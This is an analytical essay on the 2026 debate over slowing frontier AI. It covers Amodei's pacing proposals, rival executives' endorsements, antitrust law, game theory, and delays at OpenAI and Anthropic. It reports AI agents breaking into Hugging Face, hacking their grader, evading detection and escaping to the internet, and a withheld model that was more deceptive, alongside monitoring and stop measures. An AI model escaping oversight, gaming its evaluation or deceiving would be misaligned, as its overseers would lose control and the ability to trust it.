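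Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, thought the statement was too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. thezvi also wanted stronger language but thought the vagueness was worth it, because it let people with different views on the risks, and on whether it was time to slow down, sign the statement.

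Schulman signed partly because he thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that AI developers may need to coordinate. In the assurance game, such knowledge can make slowing down the better choice. Each lab now knew that senior scientists at its rivals wanted the option to slow down, but it still couldn't see what those rivals were training.

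## The September 2026 endorsement of a slower pace

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. By the end of the day, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had all publicly agreed with him. Employees of rival labs had asked in July for tools that could slow AI if that became necessary, and their bosses were now saying that it was.

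### A week of alarm

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern", one of several signs that AI was speeding up AI research. The same day, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind*. Besides his warning about scaling, he wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes, as Curi and colleagues reported. Pachocki had little to gain by alarming his company's customers, but he published three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, too late for his warning to delay it.

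Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His post had about 172 million views when *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced it. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

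Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express them more freely in private. If the warnings were only for show, one would expect them to be stronger in public. This is one person's account, but he had just given up his job and had no reason to help either company's marketing.

The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face was also still causing problems. Researchers later found that OpenAI had not disclosed an earlier episode in which its agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and shared tips for avoiding detection. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes both incidents. A company's rivals can't judge how careful it is if it can hide an episode like that.

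### Why Amodei wanted slower progress

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because models were helping to build their successors. He feared that the models could improve faster than people's ability to understand and control them.

His other reason was the Hugging Face incident. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little economic damage, but Amodei argued that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not think the problem was limited to OpenAI, since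 Anthropic and others had had similar but milder incidents.

He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to align and safeguard each model and letting outsiders confirm it, not stopping all training. He thought an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

Gaining a year or two at this stage would require a large slowdown. Suppose the critical level is the one Amodei thought was six to twelve months away. If it is twelve months away at the current pace, companies would have to slow to half speed to gain one year and to a third to gain two. If it is six months away, they would have to slow to a third and a fifth. Amodei wrote that progress "will still seem fast", which may be true at half the speed of 2026, but a cut that deep would change every lab's plans.

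### Three steps, only one of them binding

Amodei's plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors lasting access close to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
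3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with those in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Only the first step applied to Anthropic alone, and it took effect immediately. Nolan reported that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator and asked governments to require other frontier companies to do the same.

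The first step does not slow anything down. Amodei called it the key to verifying "any pacing commitments", but neither Anthropic nor anyone else had committed to a pace, so the evaluators had no commitment to check. They could still make a later agreement possible. In June, Anthropic had said it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did so, but nobody had a way to verify it. Evaluators inside Anthropic would let rivals check whether it had slowed down, and Anthropic could check its rivals if they also took in evaluators.

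### What the other executives promised

Altman went furthest, writing that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that this had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He called embedded evaluators "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would "do the same", with more to share soon (post reproduced in Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk wrote only "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Hassabis wrote that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, 2026, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

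| | What he endorsed | What he promised |
|---|---|---|
| **Amodei, Anthropic** | All three steps | Embedded evaluators, starting at once |
| **Altman, OpenAI** | Pacing in general, and embedded evaluators | The same access for evaluators, with no date |
| **Musk, SpaceXAI** | Amodei's view in general | Nothing |
| **Hassabis, Google DeepMind** | The direction of the plan, but not every detail | Nothing known |

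Altman's promise to let in evaluators is evidence for the race to the top, since a rival said within hours that it would copy one of Anthropic's practices. It also fits the theory's limit, because letting in evaluators need not slow a company down. Mark Zuckerberg, who had attacked his rivals' talk of "doom" in July, is not known to have endorsed any of it. A pact among the other four companies would therefore have left Meta free to catch up.

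### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If all developers slow down together, none falls behind, which solves the collective action problem. However, cartels also work by having competitors agree to hold back together.

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements between rivals to limit output. If oil producers agree to pump less, the price of oil rises just as if they had agreed on a higher price. AI customers pay for a service they expect to keep improving, so an agreement to slow down can raise the effective price even if the companies sell as many subscriptions as before. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, and competition would make the model twice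 as useful by the end of the year. If the companies agree to slow down and it becomes only one and a half times as useful, customers still pay $20 a month, but what would have cost them $10 now costs $13.33, an effective price increase of a third.

Agreements to slow down a technology have led to lawsuits before. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. AI developers would reply that the technology they are delaying is dangerous, unlike pollution controls. But the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in 1978, when a society of engineers defended its ban on members bidding against one another on price by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that anyone who thinks competition is too dangerous in some industry should take the argument to Congress.

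The parts of Amodei's second step therefore carry different legal risks. Courts usually weigh the benefits and harms of shared technical standards case by case, so companies could probably agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Agreeing to limit how fast they improve their models would be riskier, because it looks much more like a limit on output.

Amodei asked the government to mediate between the labs "or at least enable" their discussions. He thought it could stay out of the talks if it granted a "narrow waiver" for some of them. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes both remarks. A waiver for talks might not allow the labs to agree on a speed. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to sue them, but their customers could still sue. A full exemption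 would take an act of Congress.

An antitrust exemption was unlikely. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said "there is no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". An American exemption would also not protect the companies in Europe. Constantin pointed out that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 and that, among standards agreed between competitors, it has since given soft protection only to those on sustainability.

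### The class action

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI down, mostly through the public statements of 12 September, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* summarised the accusation as illegally restraining competition by "publicly agreeing".

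The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals replace individual accountability with collective restraint. They do not object to a company that slows down by itself, or to companies that ask Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer also argued, according to Huamani, that AI could "kill us all" if powerful companies control safety through self-serving private agreements. Both sides say they are worried about safety, but they disagree about whether competition protects it.

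The suit has several weak points. Courts do not infer a conspiracy merely because competitors act alike or say similar things, and "Dario is right" contains no terms that Musk could keep or break. The only specific promise Altman matched was to admit evaluators, which does not restrict output. The plaintiffs must also show that the alleged deal harmed them, which is hard if it did not delay or worsen any model. They also cite the employees' July statement as evidence of coordination, but the employees were asking the US government to act, and American antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly petition the government.

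The plaintiffs therefore need to show that the endorsements were more than empty statements. If the executives were only being polite, they did not agree to restrain trade.

No court was known to have ruled on the suit by early December 2026. The suit could affect the companies even if it fails, because a winning antitrust plaintiff can collect triple damages, and a cautious lawyer will advise clients facing that risk to say less. An offer alone can be risky, since the Federal Trade Commission, which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, has treated an invitation to collude as unlawful even when the other company never accepted it. If Altman had written that OpenAI would halve its pace provided Anthropic did the same, rivals would have had much more reason to trust him, but he would also have greatly strengthened the plaintiffs' case. The vagueness of the endorsements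 is therefore weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks.

### "Slow down, and stop asking for anything in return"

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, replied that companies that want to slow down should do so and stop asking the government for favours. He wanted product liability, not government approval of models, to discipline AI companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). In an interview summarised in 华尔街见闻's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, Sacks argued that making a product safe is a company's basic duty and does not justify exemptions from antitrust law or liability. He thought the companies were using safety to bargain with the government. He also suggested that fears about AI were overblown, telling CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

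He is right that antitrust law does not stop a company from delaying its own model, and even the plaintiffs accept this. Anthropic's answer has been that if one company slows down alone, that mostly changes who is in front. But Sacks called frontier AI a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI, which weakens that answer. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one lab always slows its rival if it has only one, but may speed up its rivals if it has several. Slowing down alone should therefore work better than Anthropic fears if Sacks is right that only two companies matter, but it should work less well if Google, SpaceXAI and Meta are close behind.

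Liability can't replace regulation for the largest risks, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Anthropic's investors valued it at $965 billion in the spring of 2026. If one of its models did $5 trillion of damage, the company's owners would lose at most about a fifth of that, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. In November, Amodei wrote that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by carelessness even if they comply with AI regulation, but that liability is not enough on its own. Mowshowitz agreed on both points. So by November, at least, Amodei was not asking for the liability exemption that Sacks objected to.

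Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington had better leadership, so they did not think the talks had to wait for an exemption. Altman, who welcomed the idea of a federal framework for safety, had similarly written that OpenAI did not need to wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin giving people confidence in its work.

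Altman's remark makes the lack of an exemption a poor excuse for doing nothing. Without one, companies can still admit evaluators, publish how much computing power they spend on making models more capable, or delay a model. They probably do need one to agree on a common speed limit, the part of the plan that would let them slow down without falling behind competitors. "Ruse" is therefore too strong a word for the request itself, but it would be fair if a company cited the missing exemption as its reason for not taking steps that are already legal.

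### Can the industry police itself?

Dave Karpf, who often analyzes essays by technology executives, believed Amodei was sincere but thought he was the wrong person to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that Amodei's worries clearly came second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thought that every proposal in the plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any that got in its way.

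His most specific objection concerned the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf answered that bank supervisors matter only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He argued that if Anthropic's backers paid them as well as Anthropic pays its staff, they would depend on the people they were checking, and that if they earned a fifth as much for the same work, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expected the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and failed to stop its fraud.

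Anthropic's terms partly address this, because an evaluator who can publish without permission can embarrass the company. But embarrassment may not be enough. In the earlier example of a safety promise, a developer lost 10 by keeping its word and only 4 in reputation by breaking it. If evaluators made every breach public and doubled the damage to 8, the developer would still break its promise. A government fine of 3 would raise the loss to 11, and the developer would then keep its promise. Evaluators and regulators therefore work better together, because evaluators can detect the breaches that regulators punish.

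Karpf overstated his case when he wrote that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and in June he had proposed that the government be able to block dangerous models. Karpf's better point was that the Federal Trade Commission could already do more to hold AI companies responsible for harm, without letting them design the system that would govern them.

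### Assurance or cheap talk?

In the assurance game, both developers slow down if each is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Four rivals agreed in one day that AI should slow down, but in this game such statements don't show whether a developer will do so. Even a developer that plans to race wants its rival to slow, because racing gets it 3 if the rival slows and only 2 if the rival races. It will therefore say "I will slow down" whatever it plans to do. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed this out in 1990 about games with this structure.

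Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an even chance that OpenAI will slow down. An OpenAI that meant to slow would probably endorse the essay, say with a probability of 90%. Since endorsing it costs almost nothing, an OpenAI that meant to race might do so with a probability of 80%. After the endorsement, Anthropic should put the chance of a slowdown at

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%,

which is barely higher than before and well short of two thirds. Now suppose evaluators inside OpenAI report that it has cut the computing power it spends on more capable models, and that an OpenAI that meant to race would do this only 20% of the time. The same calculation gives about 82%, and slowing down becomes Anthropic's better choice.

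Talking may make cooperation more likely than this calculation implies. In laboratory versions of such games, Gary Charness found in 2000 that people who exchanged messages before choosing often cooperated. But his subjects played for small sums and had not spent years accusing one another of bad faith.

A company might also want a joint slowdown without fearing AI. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) thought that support for pacing might be sincere, but that it would also help the leading labs strategically by giving them time to reduce the "overhangs" that advances in their models create. In AI, an overhang usually means capability that nobody has yet put to use. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month until a better one replaces it. It recovers only half its cost if it is replaced after six weeks, but breaks even if a joint slowdown lets it last three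 months. A company's position in the race matters too. Karpf thought Anthropic was winning, so a slowdown that kept everyone in place would suit it, while a company that was behind could hope to catch up during one.

These motives gave even an insincere company good reason to endorse the essay, so the endorsements are weak evidence of sincerity. If a slowdown would also be profitable, companies should find it easier to agree on one, and the agreement should be more likely to last. The danger is that they would choose the most profitable pace rather than the one safety research needs.

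Better evidence would come from acts that an insincere company would avoid. A lab could set its own limit on pace and keep it while rivals release better models. It could let its evaluators tell evaluators at other labs what it is training, as far as the law allows. It could keep an evaluator on after they publish something damaging. It is also easy to check whether OpenAI gives outsiders the access Altman promised.

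A company's private requests to lawmakers are another test. By late October, a draft AI bill written by Anthropic had leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, on which it was based. He was not sure the draft was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic may have listened to its critics, or it may have been asking for less in private than its chief executive wanted in public. The draft still contained real requirements, which a company that only wanted to look responsible would have had little reason to write.

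## Delays made and models released, August to December 2026

The executives who endorsed a slower pace on 12 September gave up almost nothing by doing so. Delaying a model is a bigger sacrifice, and OpenAI and Anthropic both made it in late 2026. OpenAI slowed down after its models had escaped their restrictions or done badly in tests, while Anthropic chose its longest delay without any such incident.

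| Delay | Length | Cause | What it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI**, announced 18 August | Two weeks | Hugging Face break-in and signs of dangerous hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release |
| **OpenAI**, announced 18 August | No end date | The same | The largest planned reinforcement learning run |
| **OpenAI**, 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | An agent reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
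| **OpenAI**, reported 28 September | October release cancelled | Poor results in alignment tests | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| **Anthropic**, announced 30 November | At least six weeks, to January | Chosen in advance | Pretraining of the next model |
| **Anthropic**, announced 30 November | 14 days for each new frontier model | Chosen in advance | Use of the model to make later models more capable |
| **Anthropic**, announced 30 November | Until its misuse filters improve | Filters not good enough | General release of new frontier models |
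| **Anthropic**, announced 30 November | Indefinite | Chosen in advance | Dozens of technical staff moved to safety work, and over 100 more moving |

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the August slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra had critical hacking abilities. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on its newest models meant for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and did smaller runs first to see how the models behaved.

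OpenAI used the pause to seal off its research environments and extend its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and they pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it covers. OpenAI will not bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The monitoring may cost more than the pause because it continues after training resumes.

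On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI released the model two days later, 16 days after announcing the pause.

The September pause began when an agent in training, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in OpenAI's filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and retested the system, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. Work resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The 11 days are counted from the incident, so the wider pause was somewhat shorter.

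Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face incident were insufficient. The first pause had therefore ended before the company's defences were good enough.

On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

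In the earlier example, a developer broke its safety promise as soon as a model failed the test. OpenAI faced a similar choice and held its model back, which is evidence that such commitments don't always fail when they become expensive. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold it back, since a deceptive model could annoy customers and one of the company's agents had got onto the internet only eight days before.

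OpenAI also made its precautions permanent. On the day of the Reuters report, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. On 18 November it set out rules for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must now pass a review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI trains frontier models without a live internet connection and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

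The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity. Staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. If those limits still apply, most of the delay in stopping a misbehaving model comes before the order.

### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay on pacing. He wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security before it trained its next generation of models. It had therefore postponed their pretraining from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. He said the decision was not prompted by an incident or a credible fear of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

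Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model immediately. Michael Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) noted that Amodei described these voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported the pause as the main news, but it had probably caused little delay by early December. Anthropic had introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and at the pace of one model every four to six weeks that AFP reported in June, its next release would have come on 7 December at the earliest.

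Moving staff is harder to undo. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of people, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), it was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. A company that only wanted good publicity would hesitate to take some of its best engineers off its next product.

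As part of this work, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and moved its most sensitive models to restricted computers. Better security makes it harder for criminals to steal a model, but it also serves Anthropic's own interests by protecting its lead over competitors.

### Releases before and after the September endorsements

Four of the five companies below introduced a new leading model in the 12 weeks after 12 September. The table lists major models and leaves out many smaller ones and updates.

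| | 2025 | 1 January to 12 September 2026 | After 12 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | GPT-4.5 (27 February), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | GPT-5.6 (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) |
| **Anthropic** | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Claude Opus 4 (22 May), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November) | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February), Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies (7 April), Claude Fable 5 (9 June) | Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) |
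| **Google DeepMind** | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February) | Gemini 4 Argon (safety report published 13 October) |
| **Meta** | Llama 4 (5 April) | Muse Spark (8 April) | Muse Wonder (12 October) |
| **xAI** | Grok 3 (17 February), Grok 4 (9 July) | Grok 4.20 (February, as a test version) | No model listed |

OpenAI's releases slowed a little. It released Astra 56 days after GPT-5.6, and GPT-6.2 Astra between 59 and 88 days after Astra. The second gap was longer because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, between 28 and 58 days after Astra. OpenAI also released a specialist hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, according to its *Safety* news page.

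Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. It took 63 days to follow Mythos Preview with Fable 5 and another 153 days to release Fable 5.2, but it released Claude Opus 5.5 during the longer gap. Meta, whose chief executive never endorsed a slower pace, released Muse Spark a year after Llama 4 and Muse Wonder only about six months after Muse Spark.

These few intervals are not enough to tell whether the September endorsements changed anything. The companies had probably begun work on most of the autumn's models before 12 September, so a slowdown that began that day might not affect releases until 2027. The table does rule out one strong reading of the endorsements, that the companies would stop releasing more capable models while they worked out a common pace.

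### Google DeepMind speeds up

Google does not appear to have announced any delay of its own, although Demis Hassabis has often warned about the race. In April 2025 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that he worried about a race to the bottom on safety. At Davos in January 2026 he said a slightly slower pace would be better for society but would require coordination. He supported the direction of Amodei's plan in September.

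By late November Google DeepMind had a new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu. The Financial Times reported that he partly credited progress in recursive self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains and faster releases, according to 凤凰网's *美国巨头“摔杯为号”！同意推迟模型训练* (2026). On a company podcast on 19 November, he said that AI agents could already propose and test hypotheses, train experimental models and check the results, and that Gemini was an important tool for building its next version.

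Kavukcuoglu was describing research in which people still take part, not AI that builds its successor alone. But he presented the feedback loop as progress, and the next day Amodei said he wanted to slow that same loop down.

The two Google leaders' positions are compatible if the company faces a collective action problem. Hassabis said slowing down required coordination, and there was none. OpenAI had paused only briefly, and Google could not inspect what OpenAI did during the pauses. In the assurance game, a developer in that position does better by racing.

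Insincerity explains Google's record equally well, because Hassabis's support for Amodei committed the company to nothing. Google could have distinguished itself from an insincere company by offering to match its rivals, for example by promising to adopt a 14-day waiting period if Anthropic and OpenAI both did so and let outsiders check. Its lawyers might have worried about antitrust law, though.

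### How fast Anthropic's research was moving

The effect of a delay depends on how fast a company is improving its models when it pauses. Anthropic invited METR to study its internal data and interview its staff. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR thought that help from AI explained most of the speed-up, but 凤凰网 reported that METR considered the estimate quite uncertain.

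The estimate covers tasks with clear goals, so it doesn't mean that all AI progress had doubled in speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* also lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it might help other developers speed up. This is a problem for any agreement that relies on outside evaluators, because the details that would best convince a rival that Anthropic had slowed down may also help the rival go faster.

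METR separately said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November, in an updated filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold counts expected as well as observed progress, and Anthropic said it based this conclusion on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress.

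The statement is more credible in a share-sale document than it would be in a blog post. But meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to pause. Under the rules it adopted in February, its duty to delay also depends on whether it has a clear lead or whether all its leading rivals are taking enough care.

### How much time the delays gained

The AI Futures Project, whose worked example Gan used, estimated how much Anthropic's measures would delay dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave these medians, each from a wide range of possible results:

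| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

For the 42-day pretraining delay, Lifland looked at how much later dangerous capabilities in general would arrive. The model's estimate was only two or three days, or about 5% to 7% of the length of the delay. Lifland thought this was slightly too low.

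The gain is small because Lifland assumed that research would continue while the training run waited. Anthropic's staff can still run experiments, improve their methods and apply more reinforcement learning to the models they have. When pretraining starts in January, they can use what they learned in the meantime.

The delays from a waiting period add up because it applies to each new model. If researchers had to wait 14 days before using each of five successive models, and research stopped completely during each wait, the total delay would be ten weeks. The real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model.

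In his figures for the 14-day wait, Lifland assumes that it stays in force throughout the "takeoff", the period in which AI rapidly automates its own development, but Anthropic has promised only a trial. For the longer wait, he assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he called generous. Amodei proposed the longer wait only for models with significantly greater capabilities. A developer could avoid a rule limited to such models by improving its models in small steps, since ten successive improvements of 5% compound to a gain of about 63%.

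One company that waits can delay the whole field only until a rival catches up. If Google is three weeks behind Anthropic and does not wait, AI that automates research will arrive at most three weeks late, however long Anthropic waits.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leads in AI are short. He wrote that only a few months usually separate the top American developers from one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, six weeks would be almost half its lead.

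Amodei was measuring how much the delay hurts Anthropic, while Lifland was measuring how much time it gains for everyone. If Anthropic's research continues so well that dangerous capabilities arrive only three days late, Anthropic also loses only about three days of its lead in those capabilities, but it could still lose six weeks of sales from its next model. The delay may therefore be a substantial business decision even if it does little to slow AI.

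Neither measure reflects how Anthropic uses the time. More than 100 extra people working on safety could make the next model safer even if it is almost as capable and comes out almost as soon. Lifland thought this gain would not be enough. He doubted that a year or two of work would show how to align superintelligent AI, and wanted companies to pause research as soon as possible. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Amodei had defended Anthropic in October by pointing out that it held Mythos back for four months, nearly three times as long as the new delay.

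### What the two companies proposed in November

Amodei wanted the law to slow everyone down. His essay proposed five requirements for frontier developers:

1. They assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test their models, and the government can block both releases and internal training.
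3. They admit embedded evaluators.
4. They wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. They may not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The first three would make it easier to check a developer, and the last two would limit its speed. Lifland supported the testing, the evaluators and the waiting period but preferred a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. He thought the science of risk assessment was too immature to avoid disputes over which models to block. A cap would require fewer such judgements.

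In October, OpenAI promised in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it would soon publish concrete proposals for pacing. It wanted a common measure of how capable each company's models were, and on 22 November Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts the next fragment of text. OpenAI tests this on private computer code that it keeps out of the training data.

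If a model gives the correct next fragment a probability *q*, its loss on that fragment is −ln *q*. Log perplexity is the average loss over the whole test, so a lower number means better predictions. Pachocki put it at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 (苏, 2026, *OpenAI又想叫暂停*). At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began solving hard mathematical problems one after another. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is standard, the typical probability given to the correct fragment rose from e^−0.99 ≈ 37% to e^−0.76 ≈ 47%.

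Pachocki expected new abilities that nobody could yet foresee at scores between 0.68 and 0.70. Under the proposed shared limits, companies would agree not to pass the first limit until they could monitor their models well enough. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for publishing its scores even though they gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. 苏 reported that others suspected OpenAI wanted shared limits to buy time.

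Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing his company's scores. He pointed out that nobody can compare the results because each company tests its models on its own code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) described his further argument that if companies agreed to limit only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index because of training after pretraining.

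An outside evaluator could answer the first objection by testing every company's model on the same secret text. The second objection is harder to answer and also applies to Anthropic's own delay. If a limit on pretraining pushes companies towards reinforcement learning, six weeks without pretraining could do the same at Anthropic. The company moved staff out of its reinforcement learning team, which makes this less likely, but Amodei did not describe the delay as a pause in reinforcement learning.

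Altman and Brockman took up Pachocki's idea on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. They proposed limits on how capable it could become relative to people, and said these limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI argued that careful companies needed shared rules to avoid falling behind, but without a checker or a penalty, a careful company would have little reason to trust that its rivals were following those rules.

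### Were the delays costly signals?

OpenAI's two pauses are weak evidence of sincerity. After the Hugging Face break-in and the September escape, even a company that cared only about money would probably have paused to repair its defences. Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but OpenAI could hardly have avoided pausing, whatever its motives.

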